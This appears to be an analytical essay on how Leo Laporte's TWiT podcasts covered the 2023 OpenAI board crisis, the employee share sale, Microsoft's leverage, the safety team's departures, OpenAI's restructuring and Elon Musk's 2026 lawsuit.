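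Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did little to check what she told him. He had not spoken to several people the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the deployment safety board, but Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

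Laporte's verdict is therefore strongest on the accusations that a director knew about directly, and weaker on the dozens of incidents in the memo, many of which reached the board third-hand. Toner, for example, had direct knowledge of the three GPT-4 enhancements and of what Altman had told the board about the startup fund. Laporte did not separate the two kinds of accusation, but he was speaking six months before the deposition.

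### Laporte's change of tone in 2026

A year later Laporte sounded much less sympathetic to the board. On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, covers the 16,000-word article and its material on possible fraud, safety and national security. The reporters had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained previously unpublished internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They described the memos, by Sutskever, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

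Two days later, on Intelligent Machines, Laporte called the article a "hit piece". He granted that Altman was "a slippery fella", but thought Farrow had spent 18 months looking for something disqualifying or illegal and had not found it. He also said he had already heard most of what it reported, partly from Hagey. He said of Altman's firing that the directors "for whatever reasons, didn't like him and got rid of him", and that they had given a pattern of deception as their reason.

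Martineau disagreed with nearly all of this, as TWiT's transcript shows. She said the directors had documents showing that Altman had deceived them, so their objection to him was more than dislike. She thought the article contained a lot of new information, including claims from people close to the WilmerHale inquiry that the firm gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally and never wrote a report. If that is right, outsiders have no way to check the review's reasoning, and its conclusions deserve less weight.

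Laporte had a better case on some details. The article said that Holden Karnofsky, a former director, had voted against OpenAI's capped-profit structure but was recorded as abstaining. Laporte pointed out that the minutes from the time also showed an abstention. Martineau replied that if someone had falsified the records, the minutes would be false too. That is true, but it means the accusation depends on what the article's sources said.

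Laporte was less convincing when he asked why employees and Microsoft's Satya Nadella would have wanted Altman back if he was so bad. Hagey had given him much of the answer a year before by explaining that the employees stood to make millions from a share sale they thought would fail without Altman.

Some of this may have been for show. Jarvis told listeners that Laporte had warned Martineau during the week that he would argue this side. But Laporte and Martineau had also been fighting about the article in private messages, and Laporte kept saying that he meant it. He explained his view as cynicism, saying that people who raise $122 billion are like used-car salesmen and that people with high integrity seldom become billionaires. When Martineau asked whether he thought that was good, he said, "absolutely not."

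Laporte's two positions are partly compatible because he applied different tests. In 2025 he asked whether a director would have had reason to be upset, and in 2026 he asked whether anyone had proved something like lying to investors about material facts. Altman could have given the directors reason to be upset even if no one had proved anything of that kind, and a board does not need proof of a crime to dismiss a chief executive. But Laporte's later phrase "for whatever reasons, didn't like him" is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that Altman lied to the directors outright, and he cited no new evidence that Altman had been honest with them.

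## Why the board lost, and what Laporte's shows said about control of AI companies

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their decision, but OpenAI could not run without people and money that the directors did not control. In her April 2025 interview with Laporte, Keach Hagey explained the board's defeat mostly in terms of incentives.

### How the firing came undone

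The directors had not planned for Microsoft's reaction. According to Hagey, when Mira Murati saw their list of people to notify, she asked why Microsoft wasn't on it. Murati then called Microsoft herself, and staff there had to pull Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, out of a meeting. Richard Campbell added that Satya Nadella had spent that week on stage telling customers that Microsoft was all in on AI. (Campbell remembered the event as Build, Microsoft's spring conference, but it was Ignite, held in November.) He thought the firing had humiliated Nadella, who had to answer to Microsoft's own board.

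Microsoft's job offer then made it safe for OpenAI's staff to threaten to leave. Hagey said Microsoft had office space at LinkedIn and laptops waiting. She suspected this was "a bit of a stunt", though people involved swore it was true. The directors couldn't safely assume that Microsoft was bluffing. Jeff Jarvis said he had not seen before that Microsoft's offer had "proved to the board that you could kill the company".

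That explains why the staff could leave, but not why they wanted Altman back. Laporte told Hagey he was surprised, because before the firing he had not thought there was "universal support for Sam Altman" inside OpenAI. Hagey answered that there was universal support for the tender offer Altman was organizing, and Laporte replied, "Oh, it was a profit deal."

A tender offer, in this case, was a planned sale in which investors would buy shares from OpenAI's employees. It would have let them turn paper wealth into cash without waiting for the company to go public. Hagey said the sale valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion, up from about $30 billion not long before. Ignoring dilution and exercise costs, a stake worth $1 million at the old valuation would be worth about $3 million at the new one:

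$1 million × ($90 billion ÷ $30 billion) = $3 million

Some employees may have stood to gain even more from the sale. Hagey said people who joined early could have a strike price, the amount they pay for each share, based on the $30 billion valuation. They would make nothing if OpenAI were still worth $30 billion, but at $90 billion, shares they could buy for $1 million would be worth $3 million, a profit of about $2 million.

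Hagey said the employees all believed the sale would collapse without Altman, because he had the relationships with investors. She summed up their reasoning as "our equity is worthless if Sam leaves". That is about right for someone whose equity had a $30 billion strike price. It is too strong for anyone who owned shares outright, since a company with ChatGPT would still have been worth something.

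Employees who moved to Microsoft might well have lost the payout they were trying to protect. Their best outcome was to threaten to leave, get Altman back and stay. This suggests the threat was partly a bluff, and the directors considered refusing to give in. If they had done so and been wrong, they would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft would have had the researchers as well as its existing rights to the technology.

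Money was probably not the only motive. Some employees admired Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. Colleagues also pressed one another to sign the letter. Hagey's account doesn't show how many would have signed without the share sale, and I doubt anyone could work that out now. But it does show that the very high number of signatures is weak evidence of what the staff thought of Altman's honesty.

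Laporte overstated how completely the directors lost. When Hagey said OpenAI had brought in more experienced corporate people, Laporte replied, "They started over, because that's the board that fired him." (TWiT's transcript includes the words just before this, "they fired the board," in Hagey's turn, but they may be Laporte's.) The group that fired Altman no longer controlled the board, but D'Angelo had kept his seat and helped oversee what came next.

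The affair also made Microsoft less willing to depend on OpenAI. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his company, Inflection AI, and licensed its technology. Hagey said Microsoft had built itself "a lifeboat", but mistakenly said that it had bought Inflection. OpenAI also had some leverage. Hagey explained that under their contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. Campbell pointed out that this gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI, unrelated to any technical measure. The clause gave OpenAI a large power on paper, but it didn't help the directors during the crisis, when they needed their staff back within days.

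### Was the reversal a form of accountability?

The reversal was arguably how accountability ought to work. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity, which had no vote on who sat on the board, and no shareholder could remove them either. If they made a bad decision, only the employees and investors could stop them. The directors had fired Altman without warning or a full inquiry, and then would not tell the staff what he had done. People whose jobs and savings are at stake are entitled to object to that.

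The employees also knew the company better than the outside directors did, and their letter accused the board of damaging OpenAI's mission. Altman did not get everything he wanted, since the terms of his return included an outside investigation and a new board.

I find this convincing as a complaint about how the board behaved, but much less so as a defence of the result. Most of those who signed the letter had not seen the evidence against Altman, so they could not judge whether he had misled the directors, and they stood to gain from concluding that he had not. If staff and investors can reverse any decision that costs them enough money, the nonprofit has control only when little money is at stake.

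The dismissal might have ended differently if the directors had warned Microsoft, prepared a permanent successor and given the staff at least one concrete example of what Altman had done. These steps would not have removed the financial pressure, but they would have made the choice harder for employees who cared about both the money and the mission.

### The safety team's departures

Laporte had given a simpler explanation of the board's defeat a year before the Hagey interview. On This Week in Tech on 19 May 2024, he said that Ilya Sutskever's "palace coup" had failed "mostly because Microsoft said hell no", and that Altman had threatened to take the whole team to Microsoft (TWiT, *This Week in Tech 980 Transcript*, 2024). He did not mention the share sale. Nadella later denied demanding Altman's return, so "hell no" is stronger than the evidence supports, but Laporte was right that Microsoft's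 position mattered a great deal.

The subject came up because Sutskever had just left OpenAI and the company had broken up its superalignment team, which was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Laporte read out OpenAI's warning from the team's launch that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that nobody yet had a way to steer such a system. At the launch, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Ben Parr, an AI entrepreneur and newsletter writer on the panel, said that according to press reports the team had not received the promised resources.

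Laporte asked whether people should worry, or whether OpenAI was behaving as though it had never needed the team. Parr recommended "concern rather than worry". He thought the new board was much more experienced than the old one. He also thought safety work mattered and that AI was moving faster than people could work out how to make it safe. But he thought other countries would not wait, which Laporte called "a very good point".

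The old board had lacked experience, and it was reasonable to want more of it. But experienced directors won't necessarily stand up to a chief executive, and Parr gave no example of the new ones doing so. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, had written on X two days earlier that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike was complaining after losing an internal argument, but he was well placed to know what his team had asked for and not received.

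Dan Patterson, a former journalist who worked at the misinformation-tracking company Blackbird AI, disliked the talk of extinction and preferred to think of the team's work as "trust and safety". Laporte had described it that way too. The label is misleading, because trust and safety teams usually deal with present misuse such as fraud and harassment, but OpenAI had set up this team for a problem that did not exist yet. When Laporte raised the popular question of what Sutskever had seen, Patterson suggested only that people who had joined a nonprofit had watched it turn into a business. Parr agreed that the explanation was probably benign, since news of a secret superintelligence would have leaked.

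Hagey's later account is closer to Patterson's suggestion than to the rumour. She said OpenAI had contained several tribes, including researchers, safety people and a startup tribe. Many of the safety people left after Altman returned. When Campbell asked whether OpenAI had pushed them out, Hagey said they had resigned, but that the company had become unwelcoming for anyone who put safety first. Their departures probably made another revolt like the board's less likely to succeed, because they were the employees most inclined to support one.

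### Karen Hao's case for outside control

On 3 September, Laporte, Jarvis and Paris Martineau returned to the question of control with Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* is a critical history of OpenAI (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 835 Transcript*, 2025). Hao said the firing had changed her book. She had planned only a few scenes from inside the company, but after the crisis she made a spreadsheet of everyone who had ever worked there and contacted as many as she could.

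She did not explain on the show why the board lost, but two of her arguments are relevant. One is that nobody at OpenAI agreed on what AGI meant. People could define it as human-level intelligence, but they did not agree on what human intelligence was, so each camp read its own beliefs into the term and fought the others over the company's direction. If that is right, the directors were defending a mission that their opponents could claim just as easily, and in November 2023 both sides did claim it.

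Hao also argued that OpenAI may never have been as public-spirited as it looked. She had once thought that money corrupted the company. She now thought the founders had chosen a nonprofit partly out of ego, to show that they were "the good guys", and had wanted to reach AGI first from the beginning. On this view, the board was trying to restrain an ambition that predated Microsoft's investment. Hao was inferring motives, and the founders could have been both competitive and sincere about the public benefit.

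Hao did not think better directors would solve the problem. She compared the large AI companies to empires because they take land and data, rely on cheap labour and have hired so many leading researchers that they influence what the public knows about AI. She likened this to oil companies paying most of the world's climate scientists. Laporte defended OpenAI's researchers a little, saying they believed they had found the only path to superintelligence. Hao replied that there had been evidence of that approach's limits from early on.

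Laporte also asked whether American companies had to press ahead or lose to China, which was close to a point he had praised Parr for making. Hao called the argument self-serving. She said Silicon Valley had asked Washington to leave it alone and restrict China instead, and the gap between the two countries had shrunk. Her evidence is weaker than she made it sound, because the gap might have shrunk faster without the restrictions. But she was right that companies benefit from the argument whether or not it is true.

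At the end, Laporte read a passage from one of Hao's essays that called for citizens and policymakers to push back against the technology giants, for regulation, and for investment in smaller AI systems. He warmly recommended her book, calling hers an important story for everyone to understand, but he didn't say he agreed with all her proposals.

### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI was still negotiating its new structure at the time, and investors had given it a strong reason to finish. In the April 2025 episode, Laporte discussed a Wall Street Journal report on a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. OpenAI would get $10 billion at first and another $30 billion by the end of the year if it completed its conversion. Laporte eventually worked out on air that the second payment would otherwise be only $10 billion, so $20 billion depended on the conversion. Hagey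 said the conversion also needed Microsoft's agreement.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the terms it settled on that October, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

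On paper, the nonprofit can still have a chief executive dismissed by choosing directors who will do it. But the weakness Hagey described remains. The restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, so employees and investors have more to lose from a decision that lowers the company's value. The Foundation now has a large holding that would also lose value. The same people fill most of the seats on both boards, so one board is less likely to act against the other.

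However, state officials have shown that they can make OpenAI change its plans. In November 2023, outsiders did that only by threatening to take away its staff or its money. OpenAI also depends less on Microsoft now. Devindra Hardawar, an editor at the technology site Engadget, said on This Week in Tech in May 2026 that Microsoft was losing some of its exclusive rights because OpenAI wanted more partners and did not want to be beholden to one. A future board might therefore face several powerful investors instead of one dominant one, which could help it or just give it more people to placate.

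### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, went to court to challenge what OpenAI had become. Laporte discussed the first week of the trial on 3 May 2026 with Hardawar, Mikah Sargent of TWiT and Nicholas De Leon of Consumer Reports. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1082 Transcript* (2026), Laporte asked whether Musk was trying to preserve AI safety or put OpenAI out of business. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had never been committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit and wanted to weaken a competitor. Laporte thought Musk had not helped his case much by testifying, particularly when he admitted that xAI had partly trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models.

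Musk's motives matter less than Laporte's question implied, because a self-interested rival can still be right that a charity broke its promises. But his motives do affect how far anyone should rely on him to protect the public, and Hardawar did not want to rely on either side. He objected that society was assigning people like Musk and Altman "to lead humanity into the future", and said he had not signed up for that. Earlier in the episode he had compared AI with toys, which companies must recall after even a slight injury. He complained that people treated deaths linked to chatbots as an acceptable loss, and Sargent agreed.

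Laporte read out reports that the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to let the lawyers argue about catastrophe and extinction. She also remarked that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. Musk lost, but the trial was never going to settle whether the restructuring was good for the public or whether the Foundation can control the company in a crisis.

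Laporte said that nobody wins these trials, because embarrassing emails come out and executives say foolish things under oath, but that they are great for technology journalists. They are also useful to the public, which learned far more about the firing from Sutskever's deposition and Toner's testimony in Musk's lawsuit than from OpenAI's short summary of its own investigation. Musk may have sued for selfish reasons and still produced some of the best evidence about how the board worked.

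### Laporte's own answer

Laporte's remarks show no settled position on who should control AI. In the May 2024 episode, he said he did not want an AI that could set its own direction. Later in the same episode he admitted, half joking, that his "secret reason" for being excited about AGI was that it might run things more rationally than people had.

By 24 May 2026 he was more worried about the owners. According to TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1085 transcript*, he said "we are in a second gilded age", in which very rich people were buying the means of communication and using them to protect their interests. One of his examples was OpenAI's purchase of a daily technology talk show. Laporte owns a competing business, so he has an interest in the matter, but the conflict he described is real. It will be hard for journalists on a show that OpenAI owns to cover its chief executive independently.

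Laporte still did not expect the giants to win, though he conceded there was "very little evidence" for that belief. He placed his hope in public resistance and in AI itself, which he thought was giving individuals powerful tools. Larry Magid, a technology journalist on the panel, had already objected that a handful of companies dominated AI. Laporte replied that he used AI every day but just didn't want "the big guys", and that he had moved his personal AI agent to a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

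Cheap alternatives give customers some power, because they can leave a company that treats them badly. But such alternatives would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when rivals were already courting the company's customers and staff and the threat of losing them strengthened Altman's side. Competition also does little for someone harmed by an AI system that another person chose to use. Laporte seemed aware that he had swapped one worry for another. He asked "What could possibly go wrong?" about a desktop gadget he had also bought, which sent his conversations to China.
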